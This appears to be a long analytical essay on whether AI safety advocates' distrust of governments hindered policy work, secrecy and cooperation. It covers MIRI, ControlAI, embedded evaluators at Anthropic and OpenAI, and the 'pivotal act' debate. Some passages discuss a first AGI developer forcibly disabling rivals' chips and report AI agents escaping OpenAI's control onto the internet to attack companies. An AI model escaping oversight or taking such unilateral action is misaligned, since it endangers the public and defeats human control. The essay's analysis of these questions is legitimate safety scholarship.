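Grace also suspected that people had motives few would offer as arguments. Some may have hoped AI would arrive in time to save their own lives. Others may have disliked sounding like Luddites, found designing minds too interesting to give up, or been reluctant to oppose other people's projects.

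One of Grace's guesses was that people in the field tended to treat any force above zero as unlimited, so they considered a regulation worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project. That reasoning is sound for a treaty that does nothing until enough governments join, but wrong for a rule that slows some projects and misses others. Someone who reasons this way will expect institutions to fail even when they could do some good.

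Grace argues against fatalism by listing valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear power, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or gene editing of babies, although they have no explicit agreement to abstain. These cases show that restraint is fairly common, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because few of these technologies had some of the world's richest companies competing to build them.

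Grace warned that this was a "one-person window" into a big community, and that things might look different in Washington or in other conversations in Berkeley. The LessWrong post *Our current big stupid* gives a similar account from a similar vantage point. It argues that from 2013 to 2023 the field tried to stop people from building dangerous AI by researching how to build AI. According to the post, advocates considered it gauche to ask governments for a ban, and were unprepared when the public turned out to be fairly receptive. One commenter disputed this history, arguing that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, hardly anyone expected general AI soon, and no one could reasonably have expected politicians to care.

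Both accounts are recollections, and figures on staff and money would be better evidence. One campaigner, who wants academic researchers to move into advocacy, estimates that fewer than 60 people work full-time on AI governance advocacy in the United States. That is very few people for the task, but the estimate covers one country at one time. Showing that pessimism kept the number down would require comparing policy and technical staff numbers over the years and knowing why people chose one kind of work over the other.

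### What the pessimists conceded

In late 2023, habryka and OliviaJ discussed how open advocates should be with officials and the public in a dialogue titled *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. A commenter who worked at OpenAI wrote that "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT. The commenter and others had predicted this beforehand, in discussions with people including Yudkowsky, and thought the doomers should now trust their other forecasts less.

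Another commenter partly conceded the point, saying they had been generally pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021. This was mainly because they knew of no policy that seemed likely to help, and were uneasy about colleagues who sought positions of power without knowing what they would do there. The commenter hadn't expected developments in AI to alarm so many people, and had since resolved to put less trust in Yudkowsky's claims about how the world works when no clear model supported them. But the commenter did not accept that events had refuted the pessimists, because governments might still intervene in ways that made matters catastrophically worse.

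According to a commenter on *Our current big stupid*, Yudkowsky still thought in early 2023 that anyone attempting AI policy was hopelessly naive. He reportedly thought they should first learn how hard policy is by trying to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The remark suggests that other people adopted their pessimism from him, which matters because shared judgments also share mistakes. If a hundred advocates each judge the prospects of policy for themselves, their mistakes will partly cancel out and some of them will try it, but if they all defer to one person, a single misjudgment can keep all of them out.

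That challenge was a reasonable test in one respect. A ban on such research looks easier to win than a ban on advanced AI, so failing to win one would be informative. But AI differs from virology in ways that could make it easier to regulate. The post itself points out that a government could restrict the manufacture of AI chips much as it restricts uranium enrichment, and chips are far harder to make than enriched uranium.

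### Other reasons to stay away

The second commenter's reason, the lack of a good policy to propose, does not depend on a low opinion of governments, because even an ideal legislature can't pass a bill that nobody knows how to write. But pessimism may have helped cause that lack by discouraging people from working on proposals, as in the example of the undrafted treaty.

Fear of losing friends and standing is a more distinct explanation. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, recalls that for about five years the people working on governance usually objected most loudly to talking publicly about extinction, because they worried it would make the field look like clowns. habryka says they wanted to keep their social capital with AI companies and with officials who would find such talk strange. Grace's list also includes the fear of alienating AI companies,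 whose staff were often friends of safety advocates and might take safety more seriously if relations stayed good.

This motive conflicts with pessimism about institutions, because people who expect nothing from officials and companies have no reason to protect their standing with them. At least some of the silence therefore came from hope of influence. The people habryka describes were also working on policy, not absent from it, but they kept quiet about their main worry.

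habryka suspects that speaking up would have worked at least a year earlier than it did, and perhaps as early as 2015, when Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, had helped the subject gain some traction. OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington, was not convinced that people could have spoken loudly before ChatGPT without the backlash they feared. OliviaJ had heard secondhand of a person whose congressional office took them less seriously after they mentioned existential risk. habryka also granted that everything might have depended on ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4.

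Some advocates held back because they thought government attention would do harm. OliviaJ leaned towards accepting silence when the reason for it was that governments might speed up AI development. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* supports that fear with the field's own history. It argues that the doomers inspired the creation of OpenAI and other leading AI companies by spreading the belief that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful, and that they are now teaching Western governments the same thing. If this is right, a decade of earlier lobbying might have started a state-run race. People who stayed away for this reason were pessimistic about governments, but they expected governments to misuse the message rather than ignore it. If their forecast was correct, their absence would have been a benefit.

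### Death with dignity

The field's best-known expression of despair is Yudkowsky's 1 April 2022 post, *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. The despair was mainly about alignment. According to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky thought humanity was very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody had a strategy that could plausibly work. He thought people should respond by trying to maximise the log odds of survival, and think of this as dying with dignity.

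On Yudkowsky's scale, each doubling of the odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving) adds one "bit" of dignity. Going from a 1% chance to 2% adds about one bit, and so does going from 50% to 67%. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* quotes a passage in which a project earns a full bit for doubling the chance from roughly 0% to what is still roughly 0%.

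Whatever raises the log odds also raises the chance itself, so for actions with known effects, using log odds changes how the work feels but not which action is best. Someone who thinks in percentages may see no point in moving the chance from 0.1% to 0.2%, but measured in bits, that gain is about as large as moving it from 50% to 67%.

So Yudkowsky's post does not advise people to give up. He asks whether dignity means accepting death and abandoning a hopeless fight, and answers that this would not improve the odds of survival. He also warns that despair can tempt people to build plans on convenient optimistic assumptions, or to do something unethical because the stakes seem to excuse it.

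A post's effect can differ from its advice, and readers of Yudkowsky's post reacted in opposite ways. *Don't die with dignity* grants the first two steps of his argument but rejects the framing as "demotivating and depressing". In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, some readers expected it to discourage people, while one wrote that it had finally persuaded them to try to solve alignment because they could no longer count on the experts. The post may have been self-reinforcing for some readers and self-defeating for others, but a handful of comments can't show which effect was larger.

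Yudkowsky then turned to politics, calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs in a March 2023 article in Time magazine. In an interview the next day, he still thought governments were very unlikely to adopt it, and admitted he had assumed the idea had no popular support. Friends had told him that people outside the technology industry were open to stopping, and it seemed foolish to him not even to say what ought to happen. His assumption about public support had gone largely untested, though testing it would have taken little effort.

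### MIRI changes course

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, followed in January 2024, announcing that policy and communications would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). It had worked mainly on alignment since about 2003. Its new first objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to.

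MIRI said it made the change because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public had responded to its warnings better than it expected. The Time article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking those present for their probability of doom. MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year. It still considered policy work very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan it knew of looked worse.

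The change supports Häggström's remark that doubt about alignment can make people work harder for agreement. Advocates compare their options, so policy becomes more attractive when the prospects of alignment fall, even if governments look no better than before. A commenter on *Our current big stupid* illustrates this by guessing that Yudkowsky first gave alignment work a 50% chance of averting doom and work on a ban 1%, and later gave them 1% and 5%. By the later estimates, a ban is still unlikely to succeed, but it is five times as likely to as alignment work. The fall in alignment's chances mattered more than the rise in the ban's, because at 50% alignment would have remained the better option even with the ban at 5%.

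Another commenter objected to the chronology, saying that Yudkowsky was close to despair about alignment well before the turn to policy and that MIRI's leaders had been pessimistic since 2016. MIRI's own record supports the objection. In December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, giving its older research modest support and writing up its views, and did not turn to governments until 2023.

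That gap is the best evidence that low expectations of government kept anyone out of policy work. If despair about alignment had been enough to prompt the change, MIRI would have moved into policy work in 2021. MIRI explains that an international agreement had seemed so obviously difficult to reach and enforce that, until recently, it had much more hope in alignment, despite the lack of progress. So for about two years MIRI doubted its research but stayed out of policy, even though it had staff, money and a famous spokesman, apparently because it thought policy was even less promising. A shortage of relevant skills may also have kept it out, since it had mostly hired and spoken to technical people.

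The move had costs for technical work, and Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, dissented in a footnote. Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and that policymakers lacked rigorous technical arguments more than they lacked public warnings. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that the belief that technical progress is hopeless has helped to draw people away from technical work, although people have often underestimated how fast scientific knowledge would grow. Ngo supports public advocacy for strong governance but thinks that campaigns to "pause AI" also carry risks. If Ngo is right, pessimism about alignment is keeping people out of research, much as critics say pessimism about institutions keeps them out of policy work.

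### What happened when someone asked

Since late 2024, a small nonprofit called ControlAI has tested how lawmakers respond to a warning that many advocates kept quiet, that superintelligence could cause human extinction. It contacts lawmakers cold and asks for a meeting. ControlAI reports briefing more than 150 British parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office. By March 2026 it counted 279 lawmakers across all countries, along with more than 90 US congressional offices (ControlAI, 2026). It also says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

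*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 British lawmakers had signed the campaign's statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About 46 of the 650 members of the Commons, or 7%, had therefore signed. Signatories include a former minister for AI and a former defence secretary.

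The statement is milder than the briefings. It says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but it does not ask for a ban. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes this as deliberate. The group first built awareness and a coalition, then made the case for prohibition, which a growing number of parliamentarians now publicly support. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reports that politicians in London increasingly think it should.

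ControlAI has since drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Such bills, which come from individual members rather than the government, very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

These figures count against the belief that lawmakers would laugh at talk of extinction. They are weaker evidence of whether lawmakers will act. Those who accept a meeting on this subject are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email, and signing commits them to little. ControlAI also supplied most of the numbers. Every meeting took place after ChatGPT had made powerful AI easy to imagine, so nobody can infer from the figures how a member of Parliament would have responded in 2018.

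### Did the pessimism bring about its own truth?

Pessimism could have caused the failure it predicted only if it changed what people did. MIRI's record and the commenter's admission make it likely that it did so for one influential organisation and some individuals. For the field as a whole, this is conjecture, because Grace's list and habryka's account give many other motives, and the same person may have had several. MIRI comes closest to a clean test because it took up policy work once its opinion of governments improved, but ChatGPT changed MIRI's view of the technology at about the same time.

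Pessimism was self-fulfilling only if the missing policy work would have made a difference. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* quotes Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, as saying in December 2025 that most lawmakers still had not heard of superintelligence. If so, they lacked information that a few dozen people could supply. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that safety researchers wrongly treat political will as fixed, when they could change it by reaching the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs will decide how much of it there is. The signatures ControlAI collected from lawmakers support the claim that outreach can change beliefs, but whether changed beliefs lead to changed laws is still an open question.

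Since 2023, others have partly made up for the missing advocates. ControlAI took about a year to gather its first 100 supporters, which suggests that a late start in raising awareness is fairly easy to make up. Expertise takes longer to build. A government that wants to restrict chips needs people who understand supply chains and inspection, and years of neglect in those subjects are harder to make up for if little time is left.

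The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that governments could have acted sooner. habryka's memory of 2015 is some evidence that they might have listened, and OliviaJ's doubts are some evidence against it, but nobody tested this at the time. At most, this history supports the claim that pessimism delayed some policy work by a few years, which would make it self-reinforcing. It would be self-fulfilling only if advocates had missed an opportunity before 2023 that has since closed, and no one has identified one.

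Advocates were also not the only people who could have tried. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Hassabis and Amodei have all said that AI poses a huge risk to humanity, and all of them are building it. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what would stop them from agreeing on a mutual pause, persuading the other people they need and working out how to check compliance. They are rich, clever and powerful, and one of them was a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. China's leader would have to be involved, but Grace doubts that anyone has shown he would not respond to reason or incentives.

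Grace asks these questions without showing that a deal is available. The four men answer to investors and governments, distrust one another, and would have to bring in developers who have said nothing about extinction. But they could test how serious these obstacles are by trying, and they are much better placed to do so than a researcher in Berkeley. If Grace is right that they could succeed, the safety advocates' years away from politics mattered less than critics suppose, because the people with the most power to arrange a pause did not need the advocates' help to start.

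## Does distrust of institutions lead to secrecy, and does secrecy weaken them?

Advocates who kept quiet about extinction withheld only an opinion, but safety organisations and AI companies have also withheld research, models and evidence of danger. This secrecy could create a vicious circle. People who expect officials, rivals or the public to misuse information keep it from them. Officials then know less about AI and make worse decisions, which seem to justify the distrust.

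Secrecy makes pessimism about institutions self-fulfilling only if distrust causes the secrecy and the secrecy leads officials to make worse decisions. Companies have commercial reasons to keep secrets whatever they think of governments, and much of what researchers hide would be of no use to officials.

*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) describes another way secrecy can backfire. It lists attempts to stop the release of research and models among the habits that make safety advocates look as if they are seeking power, whatever their motives. Outsiders have responded by criticising companies for not releasing models, and some have formed a movement for faster, open-source AI. This backlash worries advocates, who then seek more control and provoke more backlash. A later commenter objected that Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to avoid polarisation once AI safety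 becomes a prominent political issue. If the commenter is right, much of the backlash would have come anyway.

### MIRI's closed research

MIRI (2018) announced in November that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal, and could not tell which of its ideas would also help people build more powerful AI. It illustrated the problem with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of errors by calculating with upper and lower bounds, but it doesn't make computers faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to developing the software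 that can. A discovery like probability theory might speed up AI years later in ways nobody had foreseen.

MIRI's secrecy came partly from distrust of other AI developers. It was willing to consider sharing unfinished ideas with a project committed to the common good and careful about security. But it also had several reasons unrelated to distrust. Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and few outsiders found them useful. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they didn't have to ask whether each idea was safe to share.

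MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, get scientific feedback and attract donors, who would see less of its work. It also recognised that publishing late would leave others less time to build on its results. These drawbacks affected MIRI and other researchers. Officials probably lost little, since the ideas were so abstract that even machine-learning researchers had no practical use for them. More plausibly, MIRI lost outside criticism that might have shown it sooner that this research push was failing.

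### Models, methods and former staff

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly fluent text, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI distrusted anonymous users more than it distrusted governments. The delay mainly hurt outside researchers, who could not fully test OpenAI's claims for nine months.

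OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and computing power, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, because a company that wants to protect its methods from competitors can easily mention safety too.

OpenAI's agreements with departing staff threatened oversight more directly. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed people who left to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. After Piper's report, Sam Altman apologised and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. The company said it had never taken back equity that anyone had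 already earned.

Nothing public suggests that OpenAI wrote these terms because it distrusted regulators. A wish to protect its reputation is enough to explain them. But the agreements could keep regulators uninformed, and in July 2024 whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI had discouraged staff from reporting concerns to the authorities. Lawmakers who want to know whether a company follows its own safety rules depend heavily on people who have worked there. If former staff cannot reveal that they agreed to keep quiet, lawmakers may take their silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

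### The fission papers

Physicists faced a similar choice in early 1939, when they realised that a splitting uranium atom might release enough neutrons to split others and sustain a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, who feared a German bomb, asked colleagues in the United States and France to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published its neutron measurements in March and April. Szilard and Enrico Fermi then published theirs. That April, German physicists alerted their government to uranium's military potential.

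A second attempt in 1940 worked better because an institution supported it. The physicist Gregory Breit organised a review committee under the US National Research Council. Journal editors sent it papers on fission, and it asked authors to delay publishing those that might help Germany. The scheme was voluntary. Authors could still claim credit for a discovery, because the journals recorded when each paper had arrived and could print it after the war.

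Around the same time, Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold measurements showing that very pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. German physicists tested graphite that was not pure enough, concluded that it would not work and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mistake set the Germans back, but the physicists could have corrected it if they had seen Fermi's measurements.

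These physicists distrusted the German government but confided in the American one, so their secrecy did not keep American officials ignorant. But it alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission, inferred that the Americans were building a bomb, and urged Stalin to build one too.

Secrecy also spread within the American government once the army ran the project. Officials did not fully brief Harry Truman, who would be responsible for the decision to use the bomb, until 25 April 1945. This was nearly two weeks after he became president and little more than three months before the attack on Hiroshima.

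### One careless discloser

Szilard's failure in 1939 illustrates the strongest argument for secrecy. When many people hold dangerous information, any one of them can release it through a single misjudgement. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. Even if everyone means well, the person who releases the information is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

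Suppose 20 laboratories know how to make a dangerous model, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each laboratory decides independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly choosing to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If publication required three laboratories to agree, the chance would fall to about 8%.

The numbers are invented, and real laboratories do not judge independently. If they all relied on the same expert's opinion, the chance of publication would be close to 5%, since they would all be right or wrong together. But the example shows why "I think this is safe" is a weaker reason to publish when many others have the same information and have chosen not to.

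As a remedy, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should act more as the group would, for example by discussing the decision, following the majority or accepting the ruling of a suitable institution. Breit's committee fits this advice well. The argument gives less support to a researcher who keeps a finding secret because they trust nobody else's judgement, since the remedy is to trust one's own judgement less.

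A similar problem arises when any one person can block a disclosure. Suppose regulators ought to see a company's finding about a dangerous model, but 20 managers must each approve the disclosure. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the finding stays secret 64% of the time.

### Inspecting a rival without learning its secrets

Governments that want to limit AI by treaty have to prove that they are complying, and the proof may reveal other secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is rare. Inspections thorough enough to assure a state that its rival is complying may also reveal things that make the inspected state easier to attack, and that state may prefer an arms race.

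Suppose two states each insist on inspecting at least 60% of the other's large data centres, but neither will open more than 40% of its own because the rest do military work. They cannot agree. If each moved enough military work elsewhere to open 80%, both would accept any figure from 60% to 80%.

Distrust makes such an agreement harder to reach because a suspicious state demands more inspection and permits less. Two states that would each prefer a treaty could therefore fail to get one, and each could take the other's reluctance to open its data centres as a sign of cheating. In this case, pessimism about a rival produces secrecy that helps to confirm the pessimism.

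The severity of the trade-off depends on the technology. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that inspection is easier when military uses look different from civilian ones, and when the technology has not spread through the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition well. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easier to inspect, because it would need exceptionally large data centres and nobody would be using its product yet. They suggest keeping these data centres separate from the computers that run military AI. They may be optimistic, since leading companies can use the same chips to train new models and to serve customers.

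### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies face a similar trade-off when outsiders ask for evidence that their models are safe. They can deal with it by showing the evidence to an evaluator, who publishes a judgement without revealing the secrets. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has done this for Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found that the report had not adequately supported it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

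Evaluators at that stage depended on what the company chose to show them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing. External tests of models usually took place shortly before release. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind a recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

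On 15 October 2026 Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. But the company can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

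Anthropic had no veto over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that AI's help with research accounted for most of the increase.

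METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that Anthropic conceded in the private version of the same report that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official who had read only the public report would have been too confident that the speed-up was below two.

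Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that the refusal deepened concerns that companies put competition before public safety.

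White's stated reason, distrust of competitors, explains why Anthropic would not want the material published, but not why a committee could not read it in confidence, unless Anthropic doubts that the committee would keep it secret. That doubt would be a clear case of distrust leading a company to withhold information from an institution trying to oversee it. The doubt might also be reasonable, since each additional reader adds some risk of a leak.

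OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The arrangements are short. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

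Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), limit what Apollo can publish but let it disclose some of those limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

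Critics think these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complains that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could deter the employees with the most worrying things to report. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

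### What officials need to know

Secrecy harms an institution most when its officials need information for a decision and do not know it exists. As vice-president, Truman knew too little about the atomic bomb to prepare for a decision about it, and lawmakers could not ask about agreements that former OpenAI staff were unable to mention. The army was guarding a military secret and OpenAI had a reputation to protect, but no one has shown that either case began with pessimism about government.

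Keeping a dangerous method out of journals weakens institutions much less if officials know what the method can do. A minister deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know how capable it is and how well its safeguards work, but seldom needs the instructions for building it. MIRI's abstract research was even less relevant to such decisions than those instructions.

METR's redacted assessment lies between these cases. Members of Parliament know its conclusions and know that evidence is missing, so they can ask for more, but they cannot yet check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They have to rely on METR, which relies on Anthropic for access. The assessment is enough to justify an investigation, but it is a weak basis for a costly restriction that a company might challenge. If lawmakers hesitate for that reason, a pessimist might blame their timidity when the missing evidence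 was part of the cause. However, there is no documented case so far of officials making a worse decision about AI because a safety advocate who distrusted them had withheld something they needed.

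## Do plans to act alone damage the chance of acting together?

Some people who distrust governments go further than keeping secrets from them and look for ways to make the world safe without them. In a unilateral plan, a single group would secure safety without the consent or help of others. Such a plan looks better the less the group expects from others, but preparing it could make them less willing to cooperate. Pessimism about joint action would then help cause joint action to fail.

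### The case for a pivotal act

The best-known unilateral plan in AI safety is a pivotal act, a single large action that removes the danger posed by other AI projects. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reference site about alignment, uses the term for any good event that secures a win or makes one far more likely. People usually imagine the first developer of a safe and very powerful AI using it to stop all other developers by force.

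Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the most powerful developers all held back, they would only delay the point at which weaker ones gained the same ability. Building a weak, harmless AI doesn't help either, since someone else will build a stronger one. He concludes that while only one or a few developers have AGI, one of them must use it to prevent the rest from building a version that kills everyone.

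Yudkowsky also argues that no gentle action would be enough. He reasons that an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't stop every other project, and that if the job were easy, people could do it now without AI. His usual example of an action that would be enough is destroying all the world's AI chips. He says he doesn't advocate this, and uses it as a slight overestimate of the power needed. He expects every action that would work to stay outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can respectably discuss in public.

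The first step depends on pessimism about institutions. Yudkowsky accepts that restraint would be enough if progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. A treaty that achieved this would make a pivotal act unnecessary, but in 2022 he did not treat such a treaty as realistic. He was hardly more hopeful about the pivotal act, because it requires developers to align a dangerously powerful AI on the first try.

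### Critch's objections

Two months earlier, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had attacked a shorter version of this argument in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had heard it from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious.

Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects keep running after the first safe AGI appears, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. (A commenter doubted this, suggesting that the first project could help the world defend itself, deter attacks and broker agreements.) But Critch denies that the first project must destroy its competitors' hardware, because other organisations could also stop them. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other abilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can help regulate the technology.

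Companies have since produced evidence of this kind. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) points to Anthropic's Mythos model, which found critical security flaws in every operating system and web browser. Yudkowsky writes that people would have dismissed this as fantasy in 2024. But Critch's argument also requires outsiders to act on what they see, and a demonstration can't guarantee that they will.

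Critch's other objection is that a plan to shut down all other AGI projects would do harm in the years before anyone has an AGI to use. A project with this plan would need staff willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. They would find it hard to work in good faith with other organisations, which would stop supporting them. Relations inside the project would suffer too, because as it grew and people came and went, colleagues might suspect a newcomer with conventional opinions of disloyalty to the plan. If the project did acquire a powerful technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, and could do something rash that made extinction more likely.

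Competitors would probably find out about a plan to act alone, since people often move between AI companies. They would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would expect the winner to control the future. Both would give them reasons to hurry and take more risks.

The forum post *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* uses a simple model to examine the incentive to race. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race, and racing may cause a catastrophe. The post compares two worlds. In the first, whoever builds the first safe AI can use it to stop the other project. In the second, both projects continue, so a race brings two separate chances of catastrophe. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Extinction is worth −1, winning is worth 0.5, and the present situation and a rival's safe victory are each worth 0.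 Each project has a 40% chance of causing extinction. The table gives your average payoff.

| | The winner stops the other project | Both projects continue |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only you race | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Only your rival races | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Both race | −0.25 | −0.55 |

If both projects would continue, you should hold back regardless of what your rival does, because joining the race adds a second danger to the first. If the winner would stop the other project, you should hold back only if your rival does. The prospect of a pivotal act therefore creates a trust dilemma, in which each side has a reason to race if it expects the other to. But it also makes a race less deadly, cutting the chance of extinction from 64% to 40%. The post's author reports not having checked the results carefully. The model also includes only two developers, so it leaves out the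 later projects that worry Yudkowsky most.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI escaped onto the internet or a country was developing AGI recklessly. Critch's objection is to AI developers planning to build and use these powers themselves. Such an emergency is easier to imagine now than it was in 2022. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents escaped from OpenAI's control onto the internet in 2026 and attacked other companies in July. The "off switch" that MIRI wants governments to build is close to what Critch approves of, since it would give the power to public authorities instead of a competitor.

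### Can anyone persuade the outsiders?

A plan with serious side effects can still be the best one if the alternative has almost no chance of working. A commenter on Critch's post made this point in defense of supporters of pivotal acts. The commenter said they were much more pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and convincing global institutions to act on it, and were not committing a fallacy. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if nobody can get the United Nations to care. The commenter called this "the biggest crux" of the dispute, but agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action does harm.

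Another commenter guessed that most supporters also gave a pivotal act a low chance of success, but gave regulation an even lower one. The commenter suspected that this came partly from the libertarian background of some of the field's founders, and wondered whether governments were really as slow and incompetent as they assumed.

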